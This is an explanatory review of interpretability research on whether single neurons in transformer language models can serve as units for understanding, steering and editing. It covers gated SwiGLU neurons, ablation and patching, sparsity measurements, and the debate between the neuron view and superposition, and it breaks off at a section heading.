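# Single neurons as a basis for understanding, steering and editing language models

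## Neurons in a language model and the ways of changing them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which much of the computation runs through small units called neurons. A neuron produces one number, its activation, for each token of the text. Based on figures in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 models range from about 37,000 neurons in the smallest to about 1.3 million in the largest.

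Some neurons respond to an easily recognised topic. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes one in the open model OLMo-7B that activates most strongly where a review is about to begin, for instance at the line break after the description of an e-book, and that raises the score of the word "review". Others seem much harder to characterise. If most neurons did one recognisable job each, a catalogue of them would show what each part of the model does, and an engineer could change one behaviour by changing a few neurons. Researchers disagree about whether neurons can be catalogued this way and whether changing a few of them can change a single behaviour. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly a neuron computes.

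### Layers and the residual stream

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (OLMo-7B has 32). Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the vector for "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, processes each position separately and contains the neurons.

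The attention and MLP blocks each compute an update and add it to the vector, so the vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus the outputs of both blocks. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and an exponential function turns the scores into probabilities.

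The MLP output is a sum with one term per neuron, which is why it makes sense to speak of a single neuron's contribution.

### The gated neuron

In the original transformer, each neuron had one input vector and one output vector, with a simple function between them that set negative values to zero. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried gated designs, which give each neuron two input vectors and multiply their results together. Because each neuron now needed three vectors instead of two, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. The gated designs still predicted missing text better. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". One of the designs, SwiGLU, later became standard in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

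A SwiGLU neuron works as follows. Let x be the residual stream at one token, after the model has rescaled it to a standard size. The neuron has an input vector "gate", an input vector "up" and an output vector w, all of which stay fixed once training ends. Then:

activation a = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

contribution to the residual stream = a × w

The dot stands for the dot product, a number that is large when x points in the same direction as the vector and negative when x points the opposite way. SiLU, which some papers call Swish, is the function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is almost equal to z for large positive z and almost zero for large negative z, with a minimum of about −0.28 in between. So the gate value mostly determines whether the neuron does anything, and the up value determines how much and with which sign.

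The activation changes from token to token while w stays fixed, so a neuron can only push the residual stream forwards or backwards along one line, by a varying amount, however complex the conditions that activate it. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

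### Poles, and the difference between input and output

Because the up value can be negative while the gate is open, a gated neuron can have strong activations of either sign. A positive activation adds w and a negative one subtracts it. Each sign is a pole of the neuron, and the two poles can respond to quite different texts and have quite different effects. Examining only a modern neuron's largest positive activations, as older tools did, may miss half of what it does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

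SiLU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so when the gate and up values are both negative, the neuron's activation is positive, though usually weak. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) introduces a viewer that sorts a neuron's activations by all four sign combinations. The paper examines a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate value was positive and the up value negative, so the neuron subtracted w; the next word was often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The largest activations with both values positive had no visible pattern. The strongest examples concerned "again" itself only when both values were negative, which happened in 17.34% of cases, and these activations were often on the word "once" just before "again". A list of top activations would have hidden the neuron's clearest behaviour.

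A neuron's input and output can also differ in meaning. The gate and up vectors determine what activates the neuron, and w determines what it then adds. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes "John", the name of the Gospel's author and the first word of the tool's name, John the Ripper. The prompts look like an arbitrary mixture from the input side alone, and the automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The pole matters here too, because the neuron's gate is open only for negative activations, so "John" lies in the direction of −w.

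Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between neurons' input and output vectors in 12 models. Neurons in the early-middle layers tend to add something close to what they detect, which they call enrichment. Neurons in the last layers tend instead to remove the direction they detect, which is called depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write clearly along or against one of their own input directions, and the share reaches half in some early-middle layers. Even then the match is loose, and a neuron might detect Ireland and add Dublin. A neuron's gate and up vectors are mostly at right angles to each other, and in several neurons that Gerstner and Schütze inspected, they acted as two separate checks for one concept. This narrows the conditions for a positive activation. The activation is positive on half of all possible directions if the two vectors are identical, but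 only on a quarter if they are perpendicular and both values must be positive.

### A worked ablation

The simplest estimate of a neuron's effect counts only its direct contribution to the token scores and ignores the later layers. For example, if a neuron's gate value is 2 and its up value is 3, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3, or about 5.28. If the dot product of w with the vector stored for some token is 0.4, each unit of activation raises that token's score by 0.4, and the neuron adds about 2.11 in total.

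Setting the activation to zero lowers the token's score by 2.11. Since probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, this multiplies the token's odds against any token that the neuron does not affect by e^(−2.11), or about 0.12. If the token had been three times as likely as one of those tokens, its probability in a choice between the two would drop from 75% to about 27%.

The same neuron behaves very differently under other signs:

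| Gate value | Up value | Activation | Effect on the token's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | +2.11 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | −2.11 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 | +0.29 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 | −0.29 |

In the second row, removing the neuron would make the token about eight times more likely relative to the unaffected one.

The direct path leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers. Every later layer takes the residual stream as its input, so a neuron in an early layer can matter mainly through other neurons and attention heads that respond to what it adds. The estimate is therefore more trustworthy for neurons near the end of the network. The direct path also leaves out normalisation. Before computing scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, so removing one neuron's contribution changes that size and slightly rescales everything else.

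The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is one way to include the later layers, and Shone and Dunlap use it to interpret output vectors. It measures how small changes in the residual stream at one layer carry through the rest of the network, averaged over many positions in many texts. The average is an approximation, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy values from some positions corrupt it. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

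When researchers disable one component of a network, another that was previously idle sometimes also takes over part of its task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a 2023 estimate that such backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. If that held for the neuron above, an experimenter would greatly underestimate its importance, because the score would fall by only 0.63 and the token would keep about 53% of its odds instead of 12%.

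### Ablation, amplification, steering and editing

Ablation replaces an activation to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, as above, while mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some collection of text. If the average in the worked example were 1.5, mean ablation would lower the score by 1.51 and leave the token with about 22% of its odds. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, because nothing makes zero a natural resting value. Zero ablation can also push the network into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. The paper *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers, describes this risk as built into the method. The damage seen after zero ablation may therefore come partly from later layers receiving unfamiliar input.

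Amplification multiplies the activation by a number greater than one. Doubling it in the worked example would add another 2.11 to the score and multiply the odds by about 8.3.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. One form of steering is amplifying or suppressing a neuron. Another is adding the vector w directly to the residual stream, which Shone and Dunlap test as a way to control behaviour. The effect of amplification still depends on the neuron's gate, so a neuron that is close to zero on cooking recipes stays close to zero there however large the multiplier. A directly added vector, however, has its effect at every token where the engineer applies it, including tokens in recipes.

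Editing changes the model's weights, so it affects every later use of the model. Setting a neuron's output vector w to zero has the same effect as zero ablation on every text. An engineer can also replace w with another vector, which alters what the neuron adds, or alter the gate and up vectors, which changes when the neuron is active. Each of these edits applies wherever the neuron is active, not only to the prompt that motivated it. For the "John" neuron, that would include text about both computer security and scripture.

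### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Finding that a neuron is active on medical text shows only a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates three levels of claim: that an internal quantity is correlated with a behaviour, that changing the quantity changes the behaviour, and that on one particular prompt a different value would have produced a different answer. Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to establish a stronger one. If researchers can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, they have shown that refusal can be decoded from that layer. They have not yet shown that the layer produces the refusal, because an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal.

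By intervening on a neuron, researchers can test whether it is necessary for a behaviour, whether it is sufficient, and whether its effect is specific. The neuron is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if setting its activation alone produces the behaviour. Its effect is specific if it is much larger on the target behaviour than on everything else.

A component can be necessary for a behavior without being sufficient for it. Researchers usually test for the difference with activation patching, recording an activation while the model processes one prompt and inserting it while the model processes another. Copying activations from an altered prompt into the original one tests necessity, and copying from the original into the altered one tests sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention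 head carries information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there turns the combination into "Prize". Disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both are necessary. If "Peace" is missing, restoring the head alone does not bring back "Prize", but restoring the neuron's activation does, because that activation already reflects everything upstream of it.

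Redundancy produces the opposite pattern, in which each neuron is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an answer needs two points of support and three neurons each supply two. Inserting any one of the activations into a run that lacks all three produces the answer, while removing any one from a normal run leaves the answer unchanged. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves more generally, for a simplified single-block model, that the effects of patching and ablation depend on different quantities and that neither limits the other without further assumptions. If ablating a neuron has no effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron plays no part.

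*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses two corresponding measures for groups of neurons. Faithfulness is how much of a behaviour remains after mean-ablating every neuron outside the group, and its ideal value is 1. Completeness is how much remains after ablating the group itself, so its ideal value is 0, despite the name. The paper tests grammatical agreement, measured as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms after a phrase such as "The parents".

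A neuron can do well on both counts and still be useless for precise control. Removing a neuron might lower a model's accuracy by 20 points on questions about the heart and 18 points on questions about the skin. The neuron is in a sense necessary for cardiology, but it is not specific to it. Ablation is prone to this error because it removes everything that an activation carries. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the activations for the prompt "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location, and losing any of these may spoil the answer. Patching from "The Louvre is in" varies only the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence varies the language. Specificity always depends on what else the experimenter measured, and measuring few other things can make a neuron look more specific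 than it is.

### From a broad domain to a single fact

Claims about specialised neurons vary widely in how specific they are. The broadest concern a domain, such as medicine, law or computer code. Narrower claims concern a sub-domain, such as cardiology within medicine, or a relation that holds between many pairs of things, such as "is the capital of". The most specific concern a single fact about one pair, such as that Austin is the capital of Texas.

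The more specific the knowledge attributed to a set of neurons, the closer the comparison must be and the harder the claim is to establish. Comparing neurons with those for law and code may be enough to show that they belong to medicine, but showing that they belong to cardiology requires a comparison with the rest of medicine. For a relation, such as a state's capital, a good test keeps the subjects and changes the question, asking for the population of Texas instead of its capital. For a single fact, such as the capital of Texas, the test must include the capital of Ohio as well as other facts about Texas. An edit meant to change only that fact fails if it changes all state capitals, even though it would count as very precise by the standard used for domains.

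The levels do not form a strict hierarchy. The relation "is the capital of" belongs to geography, but "was invented by" applies to many subjects. The neuron for "John" does not fit any of the levels, because what its contexts share is a word in the answer. Datasets also differ in more than subject matter. Medical exam questions are laid out differently from computer programs, so a neuron that tracks multiple-choice formatting could be mistaken for a medical one.

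### Sparse autoencoders and mixture-of-experts models

Many researchers look for meaning in combinations of neurons instead of single ones. They do so because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary and then rebuild the activations from those entries. Each entry corresponds to a learned direction, called a feature, that usually involves many neurons. The rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly, so an SAE always leaves some of the model's computation unexplained.

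Many recent models also use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design, in which each layer has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the chosen experts contain 4,096 neurons per layer for each token, alongside a shared expert that processes every token. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a factor to the neuron formula, writing the contribution as routing weight × activation × output vector. The routing weight is zero when the router does not choose the neuron's expert, so a neuron may look specialised partly because the router sends its expert only certain tokens. Zhou and colleagues rank neurons by the size of their contributions on text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code, then permanently delete the lowest-ranked ones. With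 a quarter of the neurons deleted, six models kept on average between 91% and 98% of their original performance.

### Three positions

Researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about what it makes possible. Cammarata argues for the neuron as the right unit in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. In his view, a network's neurons are already its legible building blocks, and researchers can study them without first training a second model. Work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, instead treats learned features, each a vector over many neurons, as the meaningful units. A related line of work looks for components of the weights. Joshi and colleagues give reason to doubt that finding where a model represents something, whether in neurons or features, shows that changing that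 place will control what the model does.

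## The case for treating single neurons as the unit of meaning

Neurons are already part of the model, so researchers can examine them without first training a second network and checking how far to trust it. This practical advantage matters little if most neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures of subjects, and the measurements available a few years ago suggested that they did.

Cammarata recalls two of those measurements, both from 2023. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An automated OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the field concluded that networks needed untangling before anyone could study them, and turned to tools such as SAEs. Cammarata now blames most of the apparent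 disorder on weak tools and older model designs. Part of the essay makes this case for InceptionV1, the image model that first convinced many researchers that neurons were tangled, and the rest concerns language models.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Qwen3-32B is a dense model, so it uses all its neurons on every token. From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

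The percentages are of poles, and each neuron has two. If 90% of poles had one main job and a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and many of those neurons would still have two different jobs in total. In a model with 1.3 million neurons, like the largest Gemma 3, the unexplained 2–4% of poles would still number between 52,000 and 104,000.

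Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on choices about what to count. The most important is how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. According to Cammarata, including weak activations mostly adds related subjects like these and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible. Another choice is what counts as one job, since an auditor could count closely related idioms in two languages as one or two.

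The measuring tool can also make a neuron's jobs seem unrelated. An automated tool attributed unrelated jobs to the Titanic neuron because it analyzed only the preceding text, when in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. Cammarata puts little weight on any single score and included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

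Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata calls it "a working hypothesis". Potts's criticism is fair when applied to the 90% figure, which depends on judgements about thresholds and concepts that another team could reasonably make differently. The increase from 1.7% is also not a like-for-like comparison, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed between 2023 and 2026. The criticism is less fair when applied to the essay's explanation of why neurons mix subjects, because that explanation includes claims that researchers can check.

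### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls this explanation recursive generalization. During training, a neuron with a narrow job extends to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The combination would seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the first and last steps. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, gives a longer chain from image recognition, in which a neuron that at first recognises only rapeseed flowers extends to yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

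Superposition would produce different mixtures of concepts from those produced by recursive generalization. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons puts unrelated concepts in the same neuron because they rarely occur together and so do not interfere. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so knowing one thing that a neuron responds to would reveal almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalization, each thing the neuron responds to is a clue to the next, so a patient investigator can trace them one after another.

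Even if Cammarata is right that superposition is the wrong explanation, single neurons may still not be the right unit. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible explanation of it. Neurons can mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Suppose concept A activates two neurons by (1, 1) and concept B activates them by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but adding the two activations isolates A, and subtracting the second from the first isolates B. The meaningful units are therefore the sum and the difference, and either neuron alone would look like a mixture.

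An otherwise helpful argument in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) has the same gap. Linsefors expects a well-trained model near full capacity to use overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among its neurons. Overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more resources than the overlap saved. The residual stream also needs compression much more, since every layer writes to it and it has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. As evidence, Linsefors cites VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components and found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. This is a good reason to doubt that the neurons are overcrowded, but each component could still involve several neurons, as A and B do above.

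A long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two subjects, so a plausible story about a finished neuron is weak evidence for recursive generalization. The order in which the neuron acquires its associations is a better test. If the theory is right, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself", and intermediate steps should exist even where nobody looked for them. Cammarata proposed the idea in a 2021 paper on image-and-text models without having watched neurons develop, and reports that it has held up in every case observed since.

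A neuron whose concepts form a coherent chain can still be too broad for precise edits. An engineer who suppressed the rapeseed neuron to remove yellow flowers would also affect broccoli. Recursive generalization would make neurons easier to explain, but it would not guarantee that they are narrow.

### Goodfire's tests of sparsity, modes and descriptions

A month after the essay, Goodfire published more systematic evidence. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to test three ways in which neurons could have been an intractable unit. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, they might reach extreme activations on texts that no short description covers, or no description might be precise enough to predict when they activate.

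For the first, the researchers kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 expert neurons in each layer on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually came next. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% rise would lower the typical probability given to the right token from about 13.5% to about 12.8%.

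The result helps justify Cammarata's focus on strong activations, which the essay did not do, because it indicates that the model depends little on weak ones. However, an average can hide severe damage on a few tokens. If the whole increase in the example fell on one token in fifty, the right answer would become about 18 times less likely on those tokens. A model could therefore lose a rare but important ability with little change in its average loss.

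To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues studied neurons' computational roles as well as the topics of the texts that activate them. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes, each roughly one function that the neuron performs. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron performs the same function in both.

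Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. The others had a few. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare mode for "tornado". Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Modes are a more defensible unit than topics because they depend more on what the network does with an activation than on whether a human reader sees a connection. Someone must still decide how similar two sets of connections have to be to count as one mode. Modes also make the neuron less self-contained than Cammarata's phrase "legible building blocks" suggests. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, so later layers need the rest of the residual stream to tell its modes apart. The meaning of a Colorado neuron's activation therefore depends partly on what other neurons and attention heads have written there.

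AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested these descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, in passages where the neuron is highly active. Putting these estimates in place of an ablated neuron's real activations recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to restore.
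- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least demanding of these results, because random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron is specific to cardiology, its description says only "medicine", and 2% of random passages are medical. A judge using that description would accept every cardiology passage and wrongly accept 2% of the random ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the judge would score 99% even though the description missed the neuron's specialisation. Detection against random text therefore supports claims about broad domains much better than claims about sub-domains.

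A vague description is less likely to pass a simulation test, because the simulated activations have to match the neuron's in both strength and position within the passage. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.10, and 0.08 of that was restorable, the simulated activations would recover about 0.058. The remaining 27% of the restorable loss reflects behaviour that affects the model's loss but that the description missed, even in the range where descriptions work best.

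If text written from a description sets a new activation record for a neuron, that is good evidence that the description identifies a real cause of activation, but no evidence that it is complete. For example, the Colorado neuron could pass this test with a description that left out tornadoes.

### How many neurons each token needs

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model, and inneratom-ai tested whether it generalises to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense and six were mixture-of-experts. The study capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's figure of 2.9% and measured the share of neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within that limit.

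The share fell as models grew in all four dense families, which supports Goodfire. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token rose about twentyfold. The other families showed smaller rises:

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
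|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A person who spent one second on each of 286,000 neurons would need more than three days to get through a single token. Cammarata's answer to problems of this size is to have AI agents do the reading. Most questions also concern only one behaviour, which may involve far fewer neurons than are needed to keep the model's predictions intact. The number of neurons alone is not a reason to switch to SAEs, since Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

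Dense models pose a more specific problem for the neuron view. Tigges and colleagues find that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which together make up about 6% of tokens. In the largest Gemma 3, however, the average neuron is among those needed on 21.5% of tokens, so descriptions of only the extreme 6% would cover at most 28% of the cases in which a neuron is needed. Many of the other cases may be individually unimportant, and a better rule than keeping the strongest activations might need fewer neurons. Still, weak activations seem to matter more in dense models than in the model Goodfire tested, and Qwen3-32B, which Cammarata audited, is dense.

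Even for Goodfire's model, the share of neurons needed depends on which neurons are counted. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes the always-active shared expert, which Goodfire left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. The figures fit a shared expert with roughly 500 neurons per layer, since (320 + 500) / (4,096 + 500) is about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% to stay within the same limit. Goodfire's conclusion that the model is sparse still holds, but the model is less sparse than the 7.8% figure suggests.

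Expert neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and inneratom-ai did not run the check there.

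None of these measurements tests whether a neuron has a single function. A model could need only a few neurons per token even if those neurons were incomprehensible. The inneratom-ai study does not test the 90% claim, but its researchers plan to do so in a later experiment by labeling neurons.

Some of the reaction to the essay reflects the gap between describing neurons and understanding a model. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the leading models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Hilton's figure does not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what every part of a machine responds to without knowing how the parts produce a particular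 result. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

### One output, unrelated triggers

Shone and Dunlap defend neurons as the unit of meaning by examining what they add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. They apply this approach to each of three observations that led researchers away from neurons: single neurons activate on unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and facts appear to involve many neurons at once.

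Shone and Dunlap illustrate the first problem with the "John" neuron, which responds to both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, so the neuron counts as polysemantic by the usual test, even though its output is the same for both and easy to name. Shone and Dunlap argue that unrelated triggers do not imply a mixture of unrelated effects.

A neuron would be more troubling if its output vector mixed two unrelated concepts, because whenever it activated for one, it would also push the model towards the other. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

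This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different properties. The "John" neuron passes Shone and Dunlap's test easily. An audit like Cammarata's would find one job for it if the auditor noticed that "John" came next, but two unrelated jobs if the auditor looked only at the preceding text, as the tool did with the Titanic neuron. Goodfire's method could find one mode or two, depending on how much weight the grouping gives to the different earlier neurons that activate it in each context. All three studies support the case for neurons, but their numbers do not confirm one another.

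The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens, which expresses an output vector's effect in words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of the concepts a model is ready to put into words. According to the study, there is a much larger volume of automatic processing underlying those concepts. A readout in words could easily miss a neuron's second effect if it belonged to that automatic processing, for instance by changing how later layers track punctuation. The true rate of mixed contributions may therefore be higher than 1%.

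On the second observation, Shone and Dunlap moved what a neuron adds in one layer to another and found that it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes a catalogue of neurons much more useful, because researchers can compare neurons throughout the model and follow a concept from the neuron that writes it to another that uses it. If every layer had its own code, a direction that meant "France" in layer 10 might mean something else in layer 20, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer.

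The findings on facts are more mixed. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which confirms that facts involve many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled it. That is encouraging for understanding the model, but someone who wants to change a fact will probably need to find more than one clearly relevant neuron.

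### Descriptions depend on the texts behind them

Researchers describe a neuron based on the texts they happen to show the model. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. The "John" neuron shows how this could happen. A researcher using a collection of religious writing might describe it as a neuron for the author of the fourth Gospel, while one using posts from security forums might describe it as a neuron for password cracking. Each description would predict the neuron's activations well on more text of the same kind but fail on the other collection.

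BERT is much older and smaller than the models Goodfire studied, and researchers can now search billions of tokens for examples. Searching a larger collection makes them less likely to overlook a common trigger, but it helps less with rare triggers and not at all with kinds of text missing from the collection.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to Goodfire's two publications, is about that last problem. One of the original reasons for studying the insides of models was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had seen before. An explanation that works on familiar text may not help much with that. The post suggests judging an explanation of the model's behaviour by whether it is more informative than just reading the prompt. A description such as "activates on mentions of Colorado" can predict activations almost perfectly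 and still fail this test, because anyone can see whether the prompt mentions Colorado.

The post proposes testing neuron descriptions on five kinds of unusual text:

- patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process with hidden states;
- gibberish made of random words and phrases;
- "glitch" tokens and sequences, such as "solidgoldmagikarp", that cause strange behaviour;
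- system prompts, constitutions and other documents that developers emphasise late in training;
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

The newly learned patterns may be the hardest for the neuron view. A random process invented for one prompt has no name and appears in no collection, so descriptions based on subject matter would probably miss a neuron that tracks its hidden state. The neuron might still have a stable function, such as detecting "the same state as two steps ago", which Goodfire's modes could in principle reveal through its connections. Jailbreaks raise a different worry. Attackers choose their wording to get unusual responses, so a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may be a poor guide to its behaviour on jailbreak prompts.

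This objection applies less to a neuron's output, because the output vector stays the same whatever text a researcher chooses. The "John" neuron pushes towards or away from "John" whether the text is a jailbreak or a Gospel. The dataset affects only how the vector is interpreted, since the J-lens averages over a collection of texts. However, a safety team would also need to know when the neuron will activate, which the output vector doesn't show. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap combine information about outputs and activations, and find that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in finetuned models. This is closer to the unfamiliar behaviour that the dataset objection concerns.

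## The case for learned features and weight components instead of neurons

Many researchers who work with learned features accept that some neurons have a clear function, but they doubt that most do, because a language model seems to need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. If concepts share neurons, researchers must separate them before they can reliably describe one concept or change it without disturbing the others.

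### The superposition argument

A typical layer has thousands or tens of thousands of neurons, but a model that predicts every kind of text benefits from representing far more people, places, idioms and file formats than that. Very few of these concepts matter at any one token. A passage about Korean pop music seldom has anything to do with web server requests, so a model could represent both with overlapping sets of neurons and rarely confuse them.

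In a high-dimensional space, concepts can be stored in overlapping directions with little interference, provided few are active at once. A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, a common width for small language models, typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in size. A concept stored along one of them therefore shifts the reading of the other by about 4% of its strength. This interference grows roughly with the square root of the number of active concepts, so 20 of them would shift a reading by about 16% and 200 by about 50%.

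If these directions lie in the space of neuron activations, there are too many for each to align with its own neuron, so single neurons respond to several concepts. This last step does not apply to every part of a model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts neurons with the individual numbers in a word embedding, the vector that first represents a token. Rotating all the embeddings and adjusting the weights that read them to compensate would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so no single number in an embedding has a special meaning. Neurons are different because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with them. The residual stream is like the embeddings in this respect, so it could contain many overlapping concepts even if every neuron responded to only one.

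### Three concepts in two dimensions

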